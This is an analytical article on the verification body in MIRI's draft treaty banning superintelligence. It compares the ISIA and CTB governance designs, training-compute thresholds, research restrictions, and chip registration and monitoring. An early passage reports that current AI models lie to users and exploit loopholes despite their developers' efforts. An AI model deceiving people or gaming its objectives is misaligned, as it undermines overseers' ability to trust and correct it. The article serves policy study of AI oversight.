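# The verification body in MIRI's draft treaty against superintelligence

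## What the body is and who would control it

The International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) and the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) are two versions of a proposed international organisation that would check whether states comply with a ban on building artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, proposed them in a treaty it drafted in 2025 and reworked within months. For legal purposes, the team defines ASI as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Under either version of the treaty, the organisation would keep a register of AI chips, coordinate inspections, review plans for training new AI systems and gather evidence of cheating.

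MIRI wants the ban because it expects ASI built with anything like present methods to end in human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An AI's behaviour comes from an automated process that adjusts up to trillions of numbers, rather than from code written line by line, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to know how the AI will act in a new situation. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes despite their developers' efforts, and such a failure in a system that outmatches people could be permanent. Nobody knows at what point in the development of such a system the danger begins. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares this to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Experts disagree about the odds,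 but the MIRI team thinks even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, possibly for decades. The halt would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would hold for perhaps a couple of years. Governments will not trust each other to comply, so someone has to verify that they do.

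The body would check compliance mostly by watching hardware. Inspectors can hope to count AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic AI uses, because they are expensive physical objects made in a handful of factories. Inspectors can't count ideas this way. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to answer questions or do work. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. The usual standard of comparison for chips is NVIDIA's H100, which performs up to 989 trillion of these steps a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week at full speed to reach 10^22 FLOP, the size at which the later draft would require a developer to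 seek approval.

### The two drafts

On 27 August 2025 Scher, one of the team's researchers, gave a seminar on a version of the treaty with sixteen articles. That version called the body the IAIA, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. The first public draft was MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft is undated, but its notes describe the state of the art as of August 2025. MIRI credits it to the Technical Governance Team and names no individual authors.

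That first draft would create ISIA. The second draft, an appendix to the paper that Scher and colleagues released on 18 November 2025, replaced ISIA with the CTB. They published a version of the paper in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Second International Association for Safe and Ethical AI Conference. In that version, which changes nothing about the body, they repeat the description of the governing council word for word and refer readers to the longer online version for the agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, also keeps the CTB.

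The team members say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, and that most of the numbers in both drafts are guesses.

### ISIA, an agency of all the member states

MIRI copied ISIA's structure, including the names of its parts, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention for 193 states. ISIA would have three organs. The Conference of the Parties (the states in the treaty) would meet at least once a year, with one vote per state. It would set overall policy, adopt the budget and revise the treaty's technical annexes when the Executive Council recommends it. The Executive Council would have fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Conference would elect the other ten by region for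 two-year terms, five each year.

The third organ, the Technical Secretariat, does the daily work under a Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years, renewable once, and can recall. It would start with seven divisions:

- chip tracking and safeguards at chip factories
- verification of what chips are doing
- research controls
- information consolidation, which pools intelligence from member states
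- technical reviews
- administration and finance
- legal affairs and compliance

All Parties would pay for the body, on a scale derived from the UN's scale for member dues, with a floor and a ceiling that the Council sets. States could also contribute voluntarily to safety research or to helping other members use safe AI.

The Council's composition and voting rules come from the IAEA. MIRI justifies the five reserved seats by analogy with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, which it says would probably have floundered without the Security Council's permanent members, who were also the five original nuclear-weapon states. The analogy fits AI less well. Britain, France and Russia would hold seats by right, while the Netherlands and South Korea would have to win election. Yet the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that the best chips require, as MIRI points out elsewhere,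 and South Korea has two of the three firms that dominate high-bandwidth memory. The IAEA reserves places for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and an equivalent rule for chips would have produced a rather different Council. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not sign. MIRI suggests that Taiwan accept inspections by side agreement, as it already does with the IAEA under a three-way arrangement that includes the United States.

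A permanent seat on this Council also carries no veto. Each member has one vote, ten members make a quorum, and a simple majority settles most questions, including whether to approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspect site. Appointing or recalling a Director-General takes two-thirds, or ten of the fifteen members. If the ten elected states voted together, they could meet without any permanent member present, choose the agency's head, and send inspectors into the United States or China.

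MIRI does not work through that arithmetic in its commentary, but it concedes the general problem. The argument for a central agency is that one institution can keep the limits on AI precise and up to date, and that states which run it together will come to trust each other. But they need a good deal of trust to begin with. Governments might find it politically impossible to hand over so much authority, or might suspect that the agency's most powerful members control it. MIRI mentioned an alternative in passing, a narrow pact between the United States and China, which would require each of them to give up the least autonomy and could draw in other states later. By November that alternative was the team's main proposal.

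### The CTB, a body under two powers

In the second draft, the member states form a coalition with only two standing organs, an Executive Council and the CTB. There is no longer an assembly in which each state has one vote. The Council begins with two members, the United States and China. It appoints the Director-General (again for four years, renewable once), sets policy, adopts a budget that its members pay, and approves challenge inspections. It does all of this by consensus, so a proposal fails if the two disagree. Each Council member can also veto any decision of the CTB.

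The CTB also has seven divisions, but governments would do much of the inspecting. Under the first draft, ISIA would monitor the AI chips in declared facilities. Under the second, the Parties would monitor them and the CTB would coordinate. The second draft makes the same change in the clauses on moving chips into those facilities and on who may conduct challenge inspections. Scher and colleagues want each of the two powers to be able to use its own intelligence services and inspectors to satisfy itself that the other is complying. This is closer to how Washington and Moscow policed their missile treaties, by checking each other directly without a third body. Abecassis, one of the four authors, has compared the arrangement to a defensive military coalition, like those former enemies have formed against an urgent common threat.

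| | ISIA (first draft) | CTB (second draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all members | Conference of the Parties, yearly, one vote each | None; a review conference every three years |
| Executive Council | 15 states: 5 permanent, 10 elected | United States and China at first |
| Council decisions | Majority; two-thirds to appoint or recall the Director-General | Consensus; each member can veto CTB decisions |
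| Who monitors chips | The agency | Member states, with the CTB coordinating |
| Who pays | All Parties | Council members |
| Emergency rule change | Lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves | Lapses after 30 days unless both powers approve |

Scher and colleagues argue that the two-member Council matches where power over AI actually lies, and that the agreement can adapt faster when fewer states are needed to change it. The claim about speed holds only while the two members agree. ISIA's Council would seek consensus on a technical change for 24 hours and then vote, so it could overrule a dissenting superpower within a day or so. The CTB's Council could not make the change if either member refused. The second draft's real advantage is the assurance that neither power can ever be outvoted, and without that it is hard to see either of them joining.

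### Changing a rule in an emergency

Both drafts give the Director-General one power that requires no prior consent. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP limits on training, the size at which a chip cluster must be kept in a monitored facility, or the boundaries of restricted research.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to train an equally capable AI by a factor of 7.2. After another such discovery, a training run just under the legal limit would produce a system that used to require about seven times the limit. The Director-General could lower the limit to a seventh of its old value on the day of the discovery, and the new limit would bind every member state. The old limit would return after thirty days unless the Council approved the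 change.

The emergency power is meant for cases where the computation needed for a given level of capability drops suddenly, which may happen with little warning. The paper puts the historical trend at a threefold drop each year. That works out to about 9% in thirty days, which is slow enough for normal rule-making.

How well a temporary limit protects against a dangerous method depends on the Council. In ISIA, eight votes at a full meeting would keep the new limit in place. In the CTB, the United States or China could bring back the old limit by withholding approval while the dangerous method was still in circulation. Developers could then lawfully use it at full scale again. A veto might end the change even sooner. MIRI's *Summary* describes the change as lasting up to thirty days before it requires approval, but in a post about states outside the agreement, MIRI describes it as effective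 for thirty days "unless the Council objects". Article III of the first draft also does not specify whether a Director-General could reissue a lapsed change on day thirty-one.

The thirty days are a compromise between two kinds of distrust that MIRI describes in its notes to the first draft. Political leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and the experts may doubt that politicians can settle hard technical questions or keep up with the field.

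### Two states and everyone else

Under the CTB, nearly every country would be subject to rules that two countries control. Members must move their larger chip clusters into monitored facilities and stop their researchers from working on forbidden topics. States that stay out lose access to AI chips and risk sanctions, and if they move towards ASI, they risk sabotage or even military attack. Ordinary members can request a challenge inspection, attend the review held every three years and withdraw on twelve months' notice. But the Council decides whether the inspection goes ahead, and amendments need the Council's consensus.

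Scher and colleagues answer that the Council can grow. They expect it may come to include other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development, presumably including some of the chip-making countries. This is a weak promise, because the Council takes all its proactive decisions by consensus, so either founder could probably keep a candidate out. Each new member would also add a veto, and the team argues for a small Council on the grounds that more vetoes make the agreement slower to change. The May 2026 *Summary* says the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, so the team does not seem to be counting on expansion.

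A better answer is that the other states would get something in return. MIRI proposes to let them use the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial purposes, give them technical help, and cover a share of their costs, while the founding powers carry most of the monitoring burden in the early years. They would also get protection from ASI, which MIRI believes would kill their citizens no matter who built it. A government that shares this fear might well accept the bargain, but one that doesn't could see two rivals closing off the most valuable technology in the world in the name of safety. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties and lets five of them keep nuclear weapons, is some evidence that states will tolerate unequal terms. However, most of those parties also have a vote in the IAEA's General Conference, and the CTB has nothing comparable.

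Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse their domestic power to centralise AI infrastructure, monitor training runs and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, because a private company would probably build ASI first and leave one to ten people in control of it. As safeguards they suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal authority and transparency. With a Council of two, however, multilateral control means only that the United States and China can block each other, and neither has much reason to do so over how the other treats its own researchers.

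## Approving training runs and restricting research

Most of the verification body's dealings with AI developers would concern training new models. Both drafts regulate training runs by size. Anyone may do a run below 10^22 FLOP without telling the body. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report it beforehand and, in the second draft, get explicit approval. Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at that upper limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would apply to universities and start-ups as well as the largest companies.

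A lower cap, 10^23 FLOP, applies to post-training, which is further training of a model that already works, for instance to make it better at programming. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of those models are free to download, and no inspectorate could get the copies back, so people could go on using them but could not legally make large changes to them. Any training of a model older than the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer cannot resume an old model's original training under the looser limit. Neither draft specifies whether several runs on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could train an old model ten times, using just under 10^22 FLOP each time, and reach a total close to the cap without filing a report.

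The CTB may grant exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under CTB oversight, or create a presumption that the CTB will approve smaller runs. Either Council member can veto an exception, whereas the first draft required two-thirds of ISIA's Council to vote for it. Under both drafts, any unauthorised development beyond the limits is presumed to aim at superintelligence. This presumption would apply even to a hospital that trained a diagnostic model with 2×10^24 FLOP without an exception.

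### One run under the second draft

Suppose a company in Brazil wants to train a language model with 10^23 FLOP. This would take 1,000 H100s about 28 hours at the chip efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume.

Brazil must first report the run to the CTB, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. CTB staff examine the data under supervision, at the data centre or over a secure connection, and the system logs what they open. If the company holds data back, the CTB can refuse the run for that reason alone. The CTB also approves in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during training.

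An American and a Chinese inspector must then be at the data centre in person. They check the code against the AI Technique Whitelist, the CTB's list of permitted methods. MIRI expects the list to cover algorithms that existed before the agreement, so an unfamiliar one would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research. Training can start only when both inspectors have approved it in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the article doesn't set a deadline or require them to give reasons. The inspectors may not take data or storage devices from the site.

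Once training starts, the CTB can monitor it and ask for checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). If the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour, the CTB can order a pause to that run or to every run like it. In a run on 1,000 chips, though, it would have little more than a day to notice the problem and give the order. For runs of this size, the CTB would rely mostly on approval beforehand and testing afterwards.

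CTB officials can test the finished model at their own facilities or in a monitored data centre. Scher and colleagues want them to look for dangerous abilities and unexpected behaviour, and to search the training data for signs that the developer was preparing the model for uses such as automating AI research. The results would also show how capable a model can now be trained with a given amount of computation, and so whether the limits need to be lowered. Other governments may see a summary, but they can't access the model unless its owner agrees. The Director-General may publish the details if that might reduce the risk of extinction.

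The first draft was much easier on developers. The company's government would send ISIA the code and a FLOP estimate and give ISIA's staff supervised access to the data. If ISIA did not respond within 30 days, the run counted as approved. ISIA could extend the period as often as it liked by giving notice, but governments could appeal against excessive delay. The draft had no whitelist and did not require a national inspector to sign. ISIA would keep the details of a run confidential unless it found a violation, and would then give all member states enough information to judge the matter.

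Under the second draft, the CTB passes information about every declared run to the American and Chinese governments, and the Brazilian company has to show its code to officials from both. This gives the two powers much better assurance but exposes everyone's trade secrets. A slow inspector under the CTB also blocks a run indefinitely, whereas a slow ISIA would eventually let it through unless it kept asking for more time. American and Chinese inspectors would have an obvious commercial reason to stall each other's companies, and if both did so, runs in the middle band would in practice be banned. MIRI would see this as a safe failure, but it would destroy the benefits that the middle band is meant to preserve.

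### Why the limits count arithmetic

The team would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can reliably tell what a model will be able to do until it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. However, a developer can estimate a run's FLOP before it starts, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. More FLOP also generally means a more capable and more expensive model.

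The amount of computation used to train a model is only loosely related to what the model can do. MIRI concedes that a model trained on good data with good algorithms can beat one that used more computation, and that researchers poorly understand the effects of post-training. AI companies use "scaling laws" to forecast how a model's errors in predicting text will shrink as they add computation. But a lower error rate does not translate directly into a real-world ability, such as doing AI research, and the laws apply only when algorithms and data stay the same.

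MIRI therefore describes its thresholds as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to produce ASI with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. It is also betting that secret research afterwards will not make ASI possible with less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which nobody checks training runs. The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists won't cross it by accident, and models trained with that much compute have so far seemed harmless. Higher limits would be easier to police, since a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is far more conspicuous than one of 10^24 on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

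The upper limit is below the compute leading developers were already using to train models in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24. They point to a precedent in arms control, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

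Comparison with the models of 2026 is harder, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds too little public data on the computation used after initial training to work out a trend. A developer could not escape the limits by moving computation into reinforcement learning, because both drafts count it as training, and it falls under the tighter cap of 10^23 FLOP when it follows a model's initial training.

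### How fast the limits would wear out

A limit on computation holds back AI only if developers can't learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, and the computation needed keeps falling threefold a year, the trend that Scher and colleagues cite. To escape the reporting requirement, a developer would have to train the model with 10^22 FLOP, a hundredth as much, which would become possible after log 100 / log 3, or about 4.2, years. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility, would need two years to train the model at the start of that period and about a week at the end.

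The CTB could keep lowering the limits to compensate, but they would eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try. They also worry about sudden breakthroughs like the transformer. Today's models are based on deep learning, and they worry that other approaches might need far less computation from the start. They therefore want to restrict research as well as training, although they say such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

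The threefold figure has some support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (revised February 2026) lists three estimates of between roughly threefold and fourfold a year. But Scher and colleagues' figure comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any earlier model. The median of these lines gives a 16-fold yearly fall in the computation needed, and a weighted average gives 60-fold. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

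| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Time for 10^24 FLOP to become 10^22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 2 years |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 years |

The higher figures are uncertain. Epoch AI warns that this method fits each line to a handful of models and has sometimes produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune their models to do well on the tests that measure capability. Some improvements may help mainly in large runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI reviews, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that pattern holds at much larger scales, a cap on the size of runs would also hold back some of the efficiency gains, and the limits would last longer than the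 table implies.

Better data, however, could improve small models without any forbidden discovery. Epoch AI thinks that much of the recent progress came from data rather than new algorithms, partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Since the agreement lets people keep using the strongest existing models, a developer could distil them into small ones trained with less than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold below which nobody inspects the data. This would mostly spread abilities that already exist.

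Even with a perfect research ban, the training limits weaken before the agreement takes effect. MIRI set its thresholds low partly because it imagined a delay of one or two years. In December 2025 it expected the computation needed to reach a given capability to fall about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. If the central estimate was right, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 achieves what would have taken 2×10^25 FLOP a year earlier, five times the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1. The threshold no longer looks especially cautious, and a government that wanted the margin MIRI intended would now have to choose a much lower one.

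### Which research would stop

The second draft restricts research that would materially advance AI towards ASI or make cheating harder to detect. It names four kinds of work:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically cut the computation it needs
- ways to train AI outside monitored facilities or to get around the FLOP limits
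- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, stays legal if it does not advance general capabilities. The restrictions in MIRI's first draft were broader, covering any gain in the efficiency of developing, deploying or using frontier AI and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

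The CTB's Research Controls division, to which every member state sends a representative, would set the boundaries of restricted research and answer researchers' questions about them. It would class restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if governments monitored it and opened it to the division's review. Governments would have to stop prohibited research and could not fund, teach or publish it. The wording is broad so that it covers work split between countries, as when a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

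The division could change these boundaries, subject to the Council's vetoes, and would probably have to do so early. Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that the ban must cover better algorithms for running a finished model as well as for training one, but the article lists only training methods, chips and evasion. A technique that made an old model much more capable by letting it reason for longer might therefore be legal until the division acted.

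### Watching the researchers

Each government would set up or empower an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations, and provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. Because governments might be lenient with their own scientists, the division would add international checks. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it, with the person's home government observing. The division could track where these people work. The two countries could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. The first draft gave the interviews and audits to ISIA. It also called for monitoring researchers' whereabouts, which the second draft drops.

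Scher and colleagues argue that restricting research is feasible because few people are critical to frontier AI development. They counted 2,708 contributors in publications on six model families and, allowing for companies that do not list theirs, estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The critical group probably numbers in the hundreds. David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. Outside this core, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

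The small numbers are reassuring about a large secret project, which would need many of the known experts and a lot of chips. They are less reassuring about a few people pursuing a different kind of AI on ordinary computers, who Scher and colleagues admit would be hard to find. The estimates also cover only humans. MIRI warned that the research ban would become harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research spread widely, and the leading companies already use AI for part of that work. Inspectors could not check on these systems through the interviews and employment records they can use for human researchers.

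Some precedents are gentler than policing. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, and a similar program could support AI researchers who lost their work because of the agreement. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed to hold off certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Most AI researchers would probably obey a clear law. The harsher measures are for the few who wouldn't, but everyone in the field would face the interviews and employment checks.

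These checks on individuals raise the most concrete worry about authoritarian abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a private race to ASI would concentrate power far more, and that a halt would leave time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

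The reply about concentrated power works best for people who disagree with MIRI about extinction, since nobody could rule through an ASI that killed everyone. If ASI would obey its owners, the fear of a tiny group with unlimited power is a good reason to support a halt, but it doesn't justify each power in the draft. For example, Chinese officials could question a researcher who had left China for California, and the article leaves open whether the researcher could refuse. The comparison with existing American powers shows that governments can acquire such authority, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about how they use it.

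A less intrusive system would monitor organisations instead of individuals. Scher and colleagues suggest this for the chip industry, where a few rogue engineers could not build a factory. This system would be much less effective against forbidden work on algorithms, since a small group may need only an idea and some ordinary computers.

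## Registering, inspecting and monitoring AI chips

Even researchers with a better algorithm would need many AI chips to turn it into a leading model quickly. The second draft would therefore have governments gather nearly all the world's AI chips in places inspectors can visit, and then check what the chips are doing.

### Which chips count

The rules apply to any covered chip cluster (CCC), a set of AI chips that together exceed sixteen H100s in speed or in memory. The thresholds are about 15,800 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same set if they are in one place, if their machines exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, or if somebody has networked them to work together. Three standard servers in one building, each with eight H100s, make a covered cluster, as does a single GB200 NVL72, NVIDIA's rack-sized machine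 with 72 chips. Few individuals own that much hardware or have such fast connections, so the rule should not apply to hobbyists.

MIRI's first draft had no memory limit. Scher and colleagues added one to make it harder to train a model across many small sets of chips, since memory determines the size of the model each set can hold. The limit of sixteen chips is twice the number that Yudkowsky and Soares call clearly safe in their book, and the CTB might have to lower it to eight.

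The speed limit follows from the training thresholds. The H100's 989 trillion operations a second apply to 16-bit arithmetic, and it performs about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores numbers less precisely. Scher and colleagues assume that a developer uses 8-bit arithmetic and gets 50% of the theoretical speed out of the chips, which they consider optimistic but realistic. Sixteen H100s then perform

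16 × (2 × 989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate they need about 7.3 days to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't help a developer stay under the thresholds, because the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full.

The cluster limit makes a banned training run very slow, but it does little to prevent an unreported one. In one year, the largest cluster allowed outside a monitored facility could perform about 5×10^23 FLOP, which is fifty times the reporting threshold and five times the cap on further training of old models. A developer could therefore break these rules with no inspector there to notice.

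### The register

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each member state must find every covered cluster on its territory, bring it into a facility declared to the CTB, and submit a register. The register lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. States must update it at least every 90 days. A state must give 14 days' notice and wait for the CTB's approval before moving chips, even within its own borders. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Broken chips stay on the register until the CTB has certified their destruction, since somebody could otherwise repair them and use them elsewhere.

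Owners may keep their chips. A large data centre can usually stay where it is, with monitoring equipment added. Owners of smaller clusters may have to send their chips to a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could make this easier by buying the chips or subsidising the electricity. The CTB can tell a state to use fewer sites if there are too many to monitor. The draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach every cluster from an international airport within twelve hours.

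The 120-day deadline conflicts with a timetable in the same paper. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, clusters of more than 1,000 by day 10, and clusters of more than 100 by day 100. Finding all clusters between 16 and 100 would take two years. Owners should have reported every covered cluster to their governments by day 100, so the remaining time is for finding unreported ones.

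The article, however, requires states to locate and consolidate all of them within 120 days. A government that tried its best would probably miss the deadline and be in breach, and the CTB could not tell from the register whether it had overlooked some chips or hidden them. Staggered deadlines would solve this. Scher and colleagues consider them in their notes but worry that the extra time would help states hide chips and set up secret data centres.

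### Finding the chips

Larger clusters are more dangerous and easier to find. The table combines the appendix's timetable with the power the chips alone would use, at 700 watts per H100, about as much as an average American home uses.

| H100s in the cluster | Power used by the chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
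| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 0.7 kilowatts | 32 years | Never |

A data centre with 100,000 chips needs large transmission lines and gives off a lot of heat, and satellites can see both. Its owner could bury the power lines, but the digging would be slow and also visible from above. A government might instead hide the chips inside a plant that already uses a lot of electricity, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter. They think intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

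A hundred H100s would fit in an ordinary commercial building without using a suspicious amount of power, so authorities would have to rely on records and people to find clusters of this size. They could trace sales through chip designers such as NVIDIA and Huawei and server makers such as Dell, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, pay for tips, and pose as buyers on the black market. International inspectors could check samples of the sales records. This would also offer some protection against secret government projects, because even those probably bought their chips through companies that kept records.

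Most chips are in large facilities. Scher and colleagues fit a statistical distribution to data on AI supercomputers and conclude that authorities could register most chips quickly, but that registering most clusters would take much longer.

Sales records are much less useful for smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Anyone who gathered even 100,000 of them in one place could complete a banned training run in under three hours. To register these chips, their owners would have to reveal them to a body that answers partly to the United States, whose export controls the smugglers evaded. An amnesty would probably get more of these chips registered than subsidised electricity would.

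Some other proposals would avoid this problem by monitoring only new chips, which will soon provide far more computing power than the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject this because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. For example, 100,000 hidden H100s can train the same model no matter how many chips are monitored elsewhere.

### New chips, and Taiwan

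New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced ones. Most come from versions of a single manufacturing process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors would also have to cover China's own emerging supply chain.

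The CTB would coordinate monitoring of AI chips from the fabrication of processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly, until the finished chips are in a declared cluster. Any factory that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving each other's former missile plants. Chips are harder to check than missiles because their appearance reveals little about what they can do. Inspectors could still tell today's AI chips from the smartphone chips made in similar factories, because AI chips have large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

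Member states could normally sell AI chips to each other, and the CTB would track the sales. Selling the equipment that makes AI chips would require the consensus of the Executive Council, because a factory could go on supplying a state long after it had left the agreement, whereas a chip is useful for a few years. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth but not stockpiling.

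The CTB would normally refuse sales of chips or equipment to states outside the agreement. It would also have to authorise sales of many ordinary chips to them, because the draft restricts everything made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology. These states could still rent AI chips remotely in monitored data centres, unless the coalition banned that too.

The rule on equipment covers sales within a country as well as between countries, so the United States could stop a Chinese equipment maker from supplying a Chinese chip factory. Beijing may see this as a way of making American export controls permanent, although China would have the same power over sales within the United States.

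Taiwan is the hardest case. Under the side agreement that MIRI suggests, it would declare itself bound by the rules and accept inspections without becoming a member. The CTB would then normally refuse to let a Dutch company sell machines to TSMC, because TSMC would be outside the main agreement. If the side agreement treated Taiwan as a member, the sale would need the Council's consensus. In both cases China, which claims Taiwan, could block new machines for TSMC's factories. Unless the side agreement settled this in advance, Taiwan and the United States would have good reason to reject it.

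### Telling inference from training

A complete register would show where the chips are but not how they are being used. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* similarly distinguishes between checking where exported chips are, who is using them and what they are used for. A training ban depends on checking use, which is difficult because the agreement lets people keep running existing models on hardware that could also train new ones.

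The most useful difference between training and inference is how the chips communicate. In training, many chips adjust a single model together and must keep exchanging results over fast connections, while in inference, smaller groups of chips can answer separate requests. Inspectors could therefore connect the groups with slow cables, which would let the chips run a chatbot but not train a large model with the algorithms of 2025. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would make sure that nobody put the fast cables back.

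Other checks are meant to detect training. Sensors outside the chips can measure power use, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips had been running, and the CTB could have some of that work rerun to see whether the results matched. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that developers also give an independent body cryptographic commitments to their saved models and training data. A commitment is a kind of digital fingerprint that would show whether the developer later changed the models or data, without revealing them.

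The CTB could also slow the chips or restrict the precision of their arithmetic to make forbidden work easier to recognise. Later, mechanisms built into the chips or added to them could report on their use and let the Executive Council switch them off remotely. If no method gives enough assurance, operators would have to turn the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stay off.

Continuous monitoring on this scale has precedents. The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive material, while a chip doing forbidden work looks the same as any other chip.

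Military and intelligence data centres could get fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring than other data centres. Governments would probably insist on this, but the verification body would then rely on the least mature methods at the places most suited to a secret project.

### How ready the methods are

For on-chip mechanisms, Scher and colleagues rely on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. It estimates that mechanisms able to resist covert tampering by a capable state would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready in months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress by late 2025, so they assumed development would still take two to five years from then. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one or two years.

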